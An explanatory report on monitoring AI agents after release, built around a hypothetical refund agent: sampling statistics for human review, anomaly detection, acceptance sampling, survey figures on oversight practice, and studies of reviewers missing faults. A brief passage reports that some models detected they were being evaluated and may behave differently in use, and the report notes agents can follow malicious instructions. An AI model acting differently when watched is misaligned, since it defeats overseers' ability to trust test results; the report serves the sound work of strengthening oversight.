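# Monitoring AI agents after release: sampled human review and automated anomaly detection

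## What is monitored once an AI agent is at work, and what counts as abnormal?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, for example to look up an order, edit a file or issue a refund. Organisations rely mainly on two methods to notice when their agents start to act wrongly. In sampled human review, people read a chosen subset of finished cases and judge each one against a written standard. In automated anomaly detection, a program called a detector scans all the activity and flags anything unusual. A newer method is the LLM reviewer, a large language model that reads the record of a case and judges whether anything in it is wrong.

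Companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are developing ways to supervise them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% had a mature model for governing them. Besides giving false answers, as a chatbot can, an agent can use the wrong tool, follow a malicious instruction, expose sensitive information, break a business policy or act outside its approved scope (*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, 2026).

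A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent closes 50,000 cases a day with an average refund of $40, so it pays out about $2 million a day. Staff review 500 of those cases each day, or 1%, at $4 per case, for a total of $2,000 a day.

### Why tests before release are not enough

The retailer still needs to monitor its agent after testing it before launch, in part because the agent's behaviour varies. A language model produces its output partly by chance, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how a test may pass once and fail the next time although nobody has changed anything. Testers also have to decide what counts as a correct result, and they can't just compare the output with one expected answer because several different responses may be equally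 acceptable.

There is also no accepted measure of how much testing is enough, so developers use their own judgement on each project. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests dealt with matters such as security, performance, privacy and policy compliance, the last of which is most of a refund agent's job.

Real inputs also differ from test inputs. Customers confuse two orders, change their story halfway through, or try to talk the agent into something. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce this variety. They add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, and so may behave differently in use. Tests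 can also miss rare faults, since a fault that occurs in one case in 10,000 will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 cases.

After an agent is tested, the model's vendor may release a new version, the retailer may rewrite the agent's instructions (its prompt), or the payment tool may start returning dates in another format. The test result applies to the combination of model, prompt and tools that existed on the day of the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats gradual degradation as a normal feature of agents in production, because the world, the software interfaces and the users' habits all change.

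Developers could narrow the first two gaps by running each test many times and building test cases from real ones. These tests would not cover next month's update, however, unless the retailer tested again after every change, including changes that a vendor makes without notice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that developers cannot yet ensure that agents always behave as intended, and that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes do not.

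### What NIST means by monitoring

Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system goes into at least partial operation. They define "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. This covers the system and the components it interacts with directly, but not measurements of the wider world, such as how many firms have adopted AI. The definition is broad enough to include both a monthly customer survey and a program that checks every payment within a second.

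They divide the field into six categories. The right-hand column applies each to the invented retailer.

| Category | NIST's question, in short | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the right amount go to the right customer? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does the payment tool respond in time? |
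| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand the replies? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can a customer trick the agent into paying? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Do refusals respect consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers fare worse than others? |

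The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a refund that goes to a fraudster is both a functional failure and a security failure.

The report is a careful inventory of what practitioners find difficult, and it does not measure how well any monitoring method works. The team at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, some suggested by three language models. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. The team expanded its reading list to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

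The inventory is useful, and some of its entries are surprisingly basic. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline, a record of normal behaviour to compare new activity against. They also asked how far a system should stray from the baseline before somebody reacts, and what the plan is once an anomaly is found. On functionality, the category closest to the retailer's worries, participants were more troubled by how to monitor than by what to monitor. One of the open questions Rao and colleagues list is how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that humans validate.

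### What a trace records

Both methods need a trace, which is the time-ordered record of the inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs of one task. Some researchers call it a trajectory. A short trace from the refund agent could look like this.

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Input | Customer requests a refund for a kettle that arrived cracked |
| 10:02:13 | Tool call | Look up the order |
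| 10:02:14 | Tool result | Kettle, $38, delivered nine days ago |
| 10:02:16 | Tool call | Look up the returns policy |
| 10:02:17 | Tool result | Returns accepted within 30 days of delivery |
| 10:02:20 | Tool call | Refund $38 to the original card |
| 10:02:21 | Tool result | Refund completed |
| 10:02:24 | Output | Message confirming the refund and adding that other items can come back within 60 days |

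The right sum went to the right customer, but the message promises 60 days where the policy allows 30. A reviewer who checked only the payment would miss this mistake, as would one who read only the message and didn't have the policy to hand. Huo and colleagues point out that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory. An agent can fail without any error message, and a misreading at an early step may do its damage many steps later. Their examples are also much longer than the eight lines here. Work on a software issue often takes more than 40 steps, and an agent processing a loan application might make hundreds of calls to other programs.

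Someone has to set up logging to record all this. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent records and found that most logging systems sit inside the agent's own software, where code around each model call and tool call records what passes through. A smaller group intercepts the traffic from outside, for instance at a gateway between the agent and its tools. This catches activity that internal logging misses, but someone then has to work out which agent and task each action belonged to. Few systems combine the two methods, and the retailer may hold only some of the records, with the rest held by its vendors.

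According to Wang and colleagues, traces commonly include inputs, results, timings and costs, but less often include the agent's reasoning and permissions. The kettle trace lacks both reasoning and permissions. This hardly matters for the wrong return window, because the policy and the message are both on record and they disagree. But Wang and colleagues warn that detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence. For a $900 refund, a reviewer could not tell whether the payment was allowed without an entry giving the agent's spending limit, however detailed the rest of the trace was. Some tools try to reconstruct missing reasoning from the inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess.

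### Faults and anomalies

A fault is an action or case that is wrong by the organisation's own standard. An anomaly is an action or pattern that departs from what is usual. *Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), defines anomalies as patterns that do not conform to a well-defined notion of normal behaviour, which does not require an error. A case can therefore be a fault, an anomaly, both or neither.

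| | Unusual | Usual |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | A third refund on the same order | A reply that gives the wrong return window, as 3% of replies do |
| **Sound** | A correct $1,900 refund for a damaged sofa | A correct $38 refund for a returned shirt |

A detector that works well will flag both the sofa and the third refund but miss the wrong return window. A careful person who opened all four cases would sort them correctly, but the retailer's staff open one case in a hundred.

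Software needs only a baseline to find an anomaly. To find a fault, a person or program has to judge the case against the standard, and Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for live cases are often late, expensive or missing. Organisations are therefore tempted to use "unusual" as a proxy for "wrong". The proxy works fairly well for some faults and is useless for others, as three faults at the retailer illustrate.

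Fault A is scattered. The agent makes five wrongful refunds a day, or 1 in 10,000 cases, and each looks odd to anyone who inspects it. At the average refund size, they cost $200 a day, which nobody will notice in the accounts against a daily total of $2 million.

Fault B is a shift in hourly refund totals, which rise after a software update by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far figures scatter around their average. No single refund stands out, and neither does any single hour, because about one hour in six was already that high before the update if the totals follow a bell curve.

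Fault C is common but looks normal. The agent misstates the return window in 3% of cases, or 1,500 times a day. If it has done so since launch, the baseline contains many of these errors. Chandola and colleagues note that detectors which learn without labelled examples assume that normal records far outnumber anomalies. Here that assumption causes harm that is easy to miss, because such a frequent mistake is statistically part of the agent's normal behaviour.

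Baselines can also make correct behaviour look abnormal. Chandola and colleagues point out that normal behaviour keeps evolving and that the boundary around it is rarely precise. If the retailer begins to sell furniture, its first few hundred sofa refunds will all be anomalies, even if none of them is a fault.

### Three kinds of anomaly

Researchers usually sort anomalies into three kinds, and the kind decides which detector has a chance.

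A single anomaly (called a "point anomaly" in the literature) is one record that stands apart from the rest, such as a card payment far above anything the cardholder normally spends. In Fault A, a third refund of $38 on one order is ordinary in amount, so it is a single anomaly only if the detector counts refunds per order.

A contextual anomaly is a record that would be normal in other circumstances. Chandola and colleagues describe a shopper who usually spends $100 a week but spends $1,000 in Christmas week. That is normal at Christmas, but the same spending in a July week would be an anomaly. For the retailer, $80,000 of refunds in an hour might be ordinary at midday and alarming at four in the morning. Someone has to choose beforehand which context the detector considers, and a detector that ignores the hour will treat the two cases alike.

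A collective anomaly is a group of records that is abnormal together, although each record may be normal alone. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a bank customer who withdraws $500 every day for a week, when an occasional withdrawal of that size would be normal. Fault B is a collective anomaly. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) counts a sudden change of level as a collective anomaly because every point is unremarkable and the deviation is the step from the old level to the new one.

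*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) notes that some researchers merge the contextual and collective kinds, since both depend on when things happen. Under either scheme, *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* warns, some methods that find single anomalies miss the other kinds entirely. For example, an alert on any refund above $500 would never go off for Fault B. If Fault C has been present since launch, it is not an anomaly of any kind, and only a check that compares what the agent wrote with the policy can find it.

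### How to describe a check

A handful of measures are enough to compare a team of reviewers with a piece of software.

Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that a check examines. The retailer's human review has 1% coverage. A detector that reads every payment covers all the payments but none of the messages, so a claim of "full coverage" needs to specify which activity is covered.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault until a person or an automated check flags it. For Fault B, it is measured from when the update goes live, not from the first complaint by a customer or accountant. A blocking check runs before an action takes effect, so it can stop a bad refund before the money leaves, while all other checks can detect the refund only afterwards.

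The remaining measures describe how often a check is right. Recall is the share of faults that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are faults. All of them depend in some way on the base rate, the share of all cases that are faults, which is 0.01% for Fault A and 3% for Fault C.

Suppose Fault A is the only thing wrong on a given day, and a detector flags 40 cases, including four of the five wrongful refunds. Its recall is 80%. It has also wrongly flagged 36 of the 49,995 sound cases, a false-positive rate of about 0.07%. Its precision is 10%, so nine out of ten alerts that staff open will be false alarms. Staff could therefore have good reason to complain about false alarms even if the vendor truthfully advertises the 0.07% rate.

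The retailer can easily measure precision by having someone review every flagged case. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires counting the faults that the check missed, which are somewhere among the 49,960 unflagged cases.

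## How many cases must people review to find a problem?

The retailer's staff open 500 of the refund agent's 50,000 daily cases. In a checklist for organisations that deploy agents, Huo and colleagues recommend that domain experts regularly inspect a sample of traces, but they don't suggest a sample size. The size needed depends mostly on how common the fault is. Five hundred cases a day is plenty to find Fault C, the wrong return window, but far too few to find Fault A, the five wrongful refunds.

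### The chance of seeing at least one fault

Let p be the base rate and n the number of cases that staff pick at random. One such case is sound with probability 1 − p. If the picks are independent, all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so staff see at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

For Fault A, p is 0.0001 and n is 500, so each day staff have about a 5% chance of finding a wrongful refund. On average, they find the first one after about 20 days, but there is a 5% chance that they find none in 60 days, after reading 30,000 cases.

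| Share of cases that are faults | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at 500 a day | Cost at $4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (Fault C) | 99 | Under a day | $400 |
| 1% | 299 | Under a day | $1,200 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 days | $12,000 |
| 0.01% (Fault A) | 29,956 | 60 days | $120,000 |

Over those 60 days Fault A costs the retailer $12,000, a tenth of what the reviews cost. The reviews also look for other faults, but random review would not be worth setting up just to catch Fault A. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the five wrongful refunds made in a single day, staff would have to read about 22,500 cases, or 45% of that day's total.

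Even when a small random sample reveals a fault, it usually misses most of the affected cases. A faulty case is as likely as any other to be sampled, so the sample's recall on average equals its coverage. At 1% coverage, staff read about 15 of the 1,500 messages that misstate the return window each day. The retailer learns that the fault exists, but someone must then search the records for the other 1,485 or so customers.

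The formula assumes that reviewers recognise a fault whenever they open a case that contains it, but they sometimes miss it. The formula doesn't help with Fault B, the rise in hourly refund totals, because no single refund looks wrong and p is therefore effectively zero.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose staff read 500 cases and find nothing wrong. The fault rate could still be above zero, and the formula gives a limit on how far above. The limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

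(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 500 clean reviews, the limit is 0.6%, or 300 faulty cases a day. If all 300 were wrongful refunds of average size, the retailer would lose $12,000 a day while its reviewers found no faults. A month of clean reviews, 15,000 in all, lowers the limit to 0.02%, or ten cases a day. This limit holds only if the agent stayed the same all month. If the vendor replaced the model on day 20, only the reviews from the last ten days apply to the new version.

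The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.6%, fewer than one sample in 20 would show no faults. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.6%. The rule applies only when reviewers find no faults. One fault in 500 reviews raises the limit to about 0.95%, and two raise it to about 1.3%.

### How precisely a sample measures a common fault

A random sample of 500 cases will almost certainly include fault C, since the chance of missing it is about one in four million. The retailer needs to know how often the fault happens. The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 0.76 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Staff who find 15 wrong messages in 500 cases can therefore report a rate of 3%, give or take 1.5 points.

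The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reviews, so halving it takes four times as many reviews. Pooling a week's 3,500 reviews narrows the margin to about 0.6 percentage points.

The number of cases people must review hardly depends on how many the agent handles. Five hundred random cases measure a 3% fault about equally well whether the agent closed 50,000 cases that day or 5 million, so a fixed percentage is a poor way to set a review budget. Under a 1% rule, a company with 2,000 cases a day would review only 20, too few to measure a 3% fault reliably, while a company with 5 million would pay for 50,000 reviews.

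### Which cases to pick

In simple random sampling, every case has the same chance of selection. Software can draw random case numbers, or take every hundredth case from a random starting point. The first 500 cases of the morning are not a random sample, nor are 500 cases that customers complained about. Complaints are worth reading, but customers seldom complain about receiving too much money.

Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose that 1,000 of the day's cases involve an order that has already been refunded, and that these include all five of Fault A's wrongful refunds. If staff sample 250 of these repeat cases and 250 of the other 49,000, each repeat case has a 25% chance of review. With the same total of 500 reviews, the daily chance of catching at least one of the five rises from 5% to 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%.

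However, the sample no longer resembles the agent's work as a whole. Suppose the agent also misstates the return window more often in repeat cases, perhaps because those customers ask more questions.

| Group | Cases | Reviewed | Weight | Wrong return windows found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat refunds | 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| All other cases | 49,000 | 250 | 196 | 7 | 1,372 |
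| Total | 50,000 | 500 | | 27 | 1,452 |

The true error rate is 3%, but staff found 27 errors in the 500 cases they reviewed, a rate of 5.4%. Weighting each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection corrects the estimate. A repeat case had a one in four chance of selection, so it counts as four cases, while each of the others counts as 196. The weighted total is 1,452 errors, a rate of 2.9%.

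This method, inverse-probability weighting, is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many samples. A case with selection probability π appears in a fraction π of all possible samples and counts as 1/π cases when it does, so its average contribution is π × 1/π, or one case. An individual estimate can still be inaccurate. In the example, the margin of error widens from 1.5 to about 2 points because only 250 reviews now cover the group with most of the errors. Finding one more error in that group would add 196 to the estimated total.

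Risk-weighted sampling goes further by giving each case its own probability of review, based on factors such as the size of the refund or the age of the customer's account. A reviewed $900 refund that had a 20% chance of selection counts as five cases, and a reviewed $20 refund that had a 0.5% chance counts as 200. The software must record each probability when it selects cases. Every probability must also be above zero, because if staff never open refunds under $20, the retailer can't learn what happens in them by weighting the other cases.

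Extra reviews of risky cases help only if faults are more common in those cases. If Fault A's wrongful refunds had been among the 49,000 ordinary cases, the split sample would have included one on only 2.5% of days, half as often as a simple random sample.

Two of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) already use a version of this. An LLM reviewer rates its confidence in each output, and experts check the low-confidence cases along with a random share of the high-confidence ones.

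### Why ten actions from one session are not ten draws

The formulas so far assume that each reviewed item is an independent draw, but actions within one session are not independent. If a customer returns ten items in a single chat and the agent misreads the returns policy at the start, it will probably get all ten refunds wrong, so a reviewer who has read the first refund learns little from the other nine.

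Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of actions reviewed per session and ρ measures how alike actions in the same session are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose staff review 500 refunds, ten from each of 50 sessions, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 500 reviews are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. The margin of error on a 3% fault rate grows from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. If none of the 500 refunds is wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fault rate of about 3.3% instead of 0.6%.

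The simplest remedy is to draw whole sessions at random, read each from start to finish, and report the share that contain a fault. Reading 500 sessions of eight entries each then counts as 500 observations, not 4,000. Reviewers also see an early mistake together with its later effects.

Separate sessions can be related too. A badly worded product page may mislead the agent in every case about that product, and a new prompt that goes live at 2 p.m. affects every later case. Staff who draw their whole sample at noon will miss a problem with that prompt until the next day. It helps to spread reviews across the day and to treat cases before and after a known change as separate strata.

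### Rules for accepting a day's work or halting the agent

Someone has to decide in advance what the retailer will do with the results. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops left open the question of when it is best to monitor. Factory inspectors have worked on a closely related problem for about a century.

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. An inspector draws n items from a batch, or "lot", and accepts the lot if at most c are defective. Dodge and Romig published tables of n and c that limit the risk of passing a bad lot while keeping total inspection low. Their plans assume that inspectors then check every item in a rejected lot.

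The international standard ISO 2859 provides a widely used set of such plans. For a batch of 50,000 cases, its normal inspection level prescribes a sample of 500, which is also the retailer's sample size. If the retailer tolerates a fault rate of about 1%, a day's cases pass if the sample contains ten or fewer faults and fail otherwise.

| True fault rate | Chance that the plan rejects the day |
|---|---|
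| 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 42% |
| 3% | 89% |

The standard also tightens inspection after two rejections within five lots. At this sample size, tightened inspection rejects a lot if the sample has nine or more faults. After five rejections under tightened inspection, the process stops until the supplier fixes the cause. With Fault C, the retailer would halt its agent after about a week.

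The plan tolerates ten faults of any kind, so it would never react to Fault A. A third refund on one order is serious enough that a single case should start an investigation, so c should be zero for that type of fault. ISO 2859 lets users set separate limits for serious and minor defects.

This approach is also weaker for agents than for factories. A factory can keep a batch of kettles in the warehouse until the inspector has finished, but the refund agent has already sent the money. Unless the retailer holds payments overnight, rejecting Tuesday's refunds can only affect what the agent does on Wednesday.

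In 1943 Dodge published a plan that suits a stream of cases better, because it was designed for goods that leave a production line one after another. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row are sound. They then check only a fraction until they find a defect, when they return to checking every item. After each prompt update, the retailer could review every case until 100 in a row were sound and then review one in 100. With Fault C present, staff would keep returning to full review and would have to read about 8,800 cases a day. That is more than they can read, and the growing backlog would be a good reason to pause the agent.

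Abraham Wald's sequential test, also from 1943, lets reviewers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The retailer chooses an acceptable fault rate, such as 1%, and an unacceptable one, such as 3%. After each review, staff update the ratio of the results' probability at a 3% fault rate to their probability at a 1% rate. The ratio starts at 1. A fault multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and a sound case multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the retailer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly halting the agent and a 5% risk of wrongly passing it, staff halt it when the ratio reaches 19 and pass it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

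If the first three cases reviewed are all faulty, the ratio reaches 27 and the test halts the agent at once. The agent passes if the first 145 cases are all sound. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 200 reviews on average if the true rate is 3% and about 290 if it is 1%. A fixed-size sample with the same error risks needs around 500. If reviews are spread evenly over the day, the retailer would usually learn about Fault C by mid-morning or noon instead of the evening. A rate of just under 2% takes longer to judge, about 390 reviews on average, and a single test can take many more, so users generally cap the number of reviews.

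Staff have to fix the limits of 19 and 1/19 before the review starts. If they instead recalculate an ordinary margin of error after every case and stop the first time the result looks bad, they will halt a sound agent much more than 5% of the time. Rare faults still take many reviews to find with this test. It would need about 19,000 reviews on average to tell a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.001% if the true rate is 0.01%.

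### How financial auditors choose their samples

The same arithmetic applies when auditors check whether a company's controls work, for example whether a manager signed each large payment. Auditors set a tolerable rate of failures and look up the sample size in a table. For a tolerable rate of 5%, with no failures expected and 95% confidence, the standard sample size is 59 items, and the rule of three gives 60.

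Many auditors test whether an amount in the accounts is right by using monetary-unit sampling, which gives each dollar, rather than each payment, the same chance of selection. Suppose an auditor would tolerate an error of $40,000 in the agent's $2 million of daily refunds. Dividing $40,000 by three gives an interval of $13,333, so the auditor picks a random starting point, takes every 13,333rd dollar and examines the refunds those dollars belong to, about 150 in all. A refund's chance of selection is proportional to its size, so a $1,900 sofa refund has a 14% chance and a $38 shirt refund has a 0.3% chance.

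This is risk-weighted sampling with money as the measure of risk, and it works well for ruling out large errors in the total. But Fault A, at $200 a day, is far below what the auditor would consider material. Fault C is a wrong sentence in a message, so the size of a payment doesn't indicate whether the fault is present.

Auditors also examine items they choose by judgement, such as payments made just before the year's end. Auditing standards do not let them project the results from those items onto the rest of the accounts. The retailer should likewise use complaints and flagged cases to find faults, but not to estimate how many there are.

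### How many organisations review live output

Human review is common, according to surveys from 2025 and 2026, but the surveys measure it in different ways and few include a question about how much of the output people read.

The academic study by Pan and colleagues combined 20 interviews with an online survey that ran from July to October 2025. Of the 306 survey respondents, 86 had an agent in live or pilot use, and only 31 of those answered the question about evaluation. Of these 31, 74% relied on people to check whether outputs were correct, and 52% used an LLM reviewer. Even with a random sample, 31 answers would leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The survey recruited respondents through an AI summit, a meet-up, an online course and professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.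 The 74% also includes checks during development and expert approval of each action beforehand, so it does not measure how common sampled review is.

Companies that sell monitoring tools have run larger surveys. For *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), Dynatrace commissioned a survey in November and December 2025 of 919 senior leaders at firms with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these respondents, 47% named human review of agent outputs as a way they validate agents, and 41% named monitoring for drift or anomalies. They also reported that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the 47%, because if fewer than half of the firms review outputs, the average share across firms cannot reach 69% unless respondents counted some other kind of verification. Senior leaders may also not know how many cases their staff review.

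LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is based on 1,340 responses to a public survey in the same two months, nearly half of them from companies with fewer than 100 people. It found that 59.8% used human review, apparently as a share of those who evaluate their agents at all. Among respondents with live agents, 94% had some way to observe what the agents did, but only 44.8% evaluated live activity and 22.8% did no evaluation. Many organisations therefore keep traces that neither people nor software evaluate.

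Such figures depend heavily on how a survey recruits its respondents. In the LangChain survey, 57% of respondents had agents in production, while Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (August 2025) found that 95 of 1,837 did, about 5%. Among those 95, 42% of firms in regulated industries planned to add approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of the others. These are plans and don't measure current practice.

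In another large survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI*, 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review all of its output before use, and a similar share said that they check 20% or less. The retailer, at 1%, would be in the second group. However, the 1,491 participants answered in July 2024, and the question concerned generated content in general, such as chatbot replies and marketing images. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether organisations had determined how and when outputs need human validation, which doesn't measure how much output people review. They also found that 40% of large organisations were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, so the share of output that people review will fall unless review teams grow as fast.

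Many organisations keep the problem manageable by giving agents small tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The interview study *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) describes four companies whose agents write documentation or review code. People, tests or other safeguards check the output before anyone builds on it. One company in a safety-regulated field required two people to evaluate each code review. Participants worried that they would lose track of their own software as agents produced code faster than people could read it.

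At AI developers, the share of agent activity that people review can be very small. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that these companies have published about the agents they use internally. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. That is about 0.0001% of the agents' activity or less. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding traces went to further review.

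People choose which 50 transcripts to read after software has filtered and summarised the flagged ones, so nobody can work out the weights needed to estimate what share of the flags were real problems. A random sample of 50 flagged transcripts would give that share to within 14 percentage points at worst. Either way, 50 flagged transcripts contain no information about faults that the monitors missed.

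## How often do human reviewers miss a fault in front of them?

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who opens a faulty case notices the fault. In experiments, people have missed from a few per cent of errors to well over half. When its reviewers miss faults, the retailer underestimates how common Fault C (the wrong return window) is and takes longer to detect Fault A (the five wrongful refunds a day).

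### The rare-target effect

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for a target object in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained a target, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's team proposed that people who repeatedly and correctly answer "nothing here" start to give up each search a little sooner.

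Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment in 2007, described in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among other objects in 1,400 displays. Half of the group missed 10% of the tools when tools appeared in 50% of displays, 19% when they appeared in 10%, and 31% when they appeared in 2%. The other half, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4%, 10% and 10% respectively. Many of the misses were therefore hasty key presses by people who had seen the tool. Answers took less than three seconds on average, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the same slips would affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

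Later evidence from a hospital suggests that experts doing slower work also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

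Very rare targets may be much harder to find. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Fault A is even rarer, occurring in 0.01% of cases.

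Rarity can also lead people to flag too much. As clear faults become scarce, people may widen their idea of what counts as a fault, so the retailer's reviewers might start marking curt but accurate replies. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback on answers determines which of the two effects occurs.

All these experiments used images or simple displays, so their miss rates don't apply directly to traces. A reviewer reads a trace in order, over minutes, and can go back, which should prevent most hasty slips. But the temptation to stop early remains, and someone who has read thousands of sound refunds may no longer open the order's refund history, where a third refund would show up. For the retailer, a 30% miss rate is a reasonable planning assumption until it has measured its own reviewers.

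### How well people judge the work of agents

People also miss many faults in agents' work when faults are common. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. With the standard trace display, participants judged 73% of the answers correctly and spent about four minutes on each. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers and rejected two of 24 correct ones.

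A new display with a checklist and links to the evidence raised accuracy to 77%, but participants still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. Their average confidence in those 11 misjudgements was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the standard display. In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with the kettle trace, because every step before the final message is correct.

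Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who wrote short programs with a coding agent. They planted defects that the supplied tests did not reveal, and participants fixed 28 of 71. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at four or five out of five. These participants were using the agent to do a task, unlike the retailer's reviewers, who only check finished cases.

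Most of them checked the code, but often in a way that could not expose the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed 26 of the 40 defects where they tested a risk specific to the task, and two of the 31 where they did not. Better programmers may have been more likely to run such tests, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

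Reviewers also tend to accept an answer that software has already filled in. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules, even though every screen showed those rules. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. Finding Fault C also requires comparing a statement with a rule, although "30 days" is a simpler rule than those of emissions accounting.

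Experts are not reliably better than other reviewers at catching faults. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' answers to more subjective questions shifted towards a language model's suggestions. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), people avoided this influence by judging each trace before they saw the LLM reviewer's verdict. The retailer could easily do the same.

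*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. A trained reviewer with the returns policy at hand might do better than these participants, or worse after reviewing sixty refunds in a day.

### Time per trace and agreement between reviewers

The retailer pays $4 per review. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, that buys eight minutes, which is plenty for the eight-line kettle trace but too little for many others. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* spent 8 to 12 minutes on each trace. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators averaged about 20 minutes for customer-service tasks and 30 for data-analysis code. *TRAIL* (2025) reports 30 to 40 minutes for a first reading and nearly two hours including four rounds of verification. These annotators had to locate and classify errors, which takes longer than deciding whether a case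 is sound.

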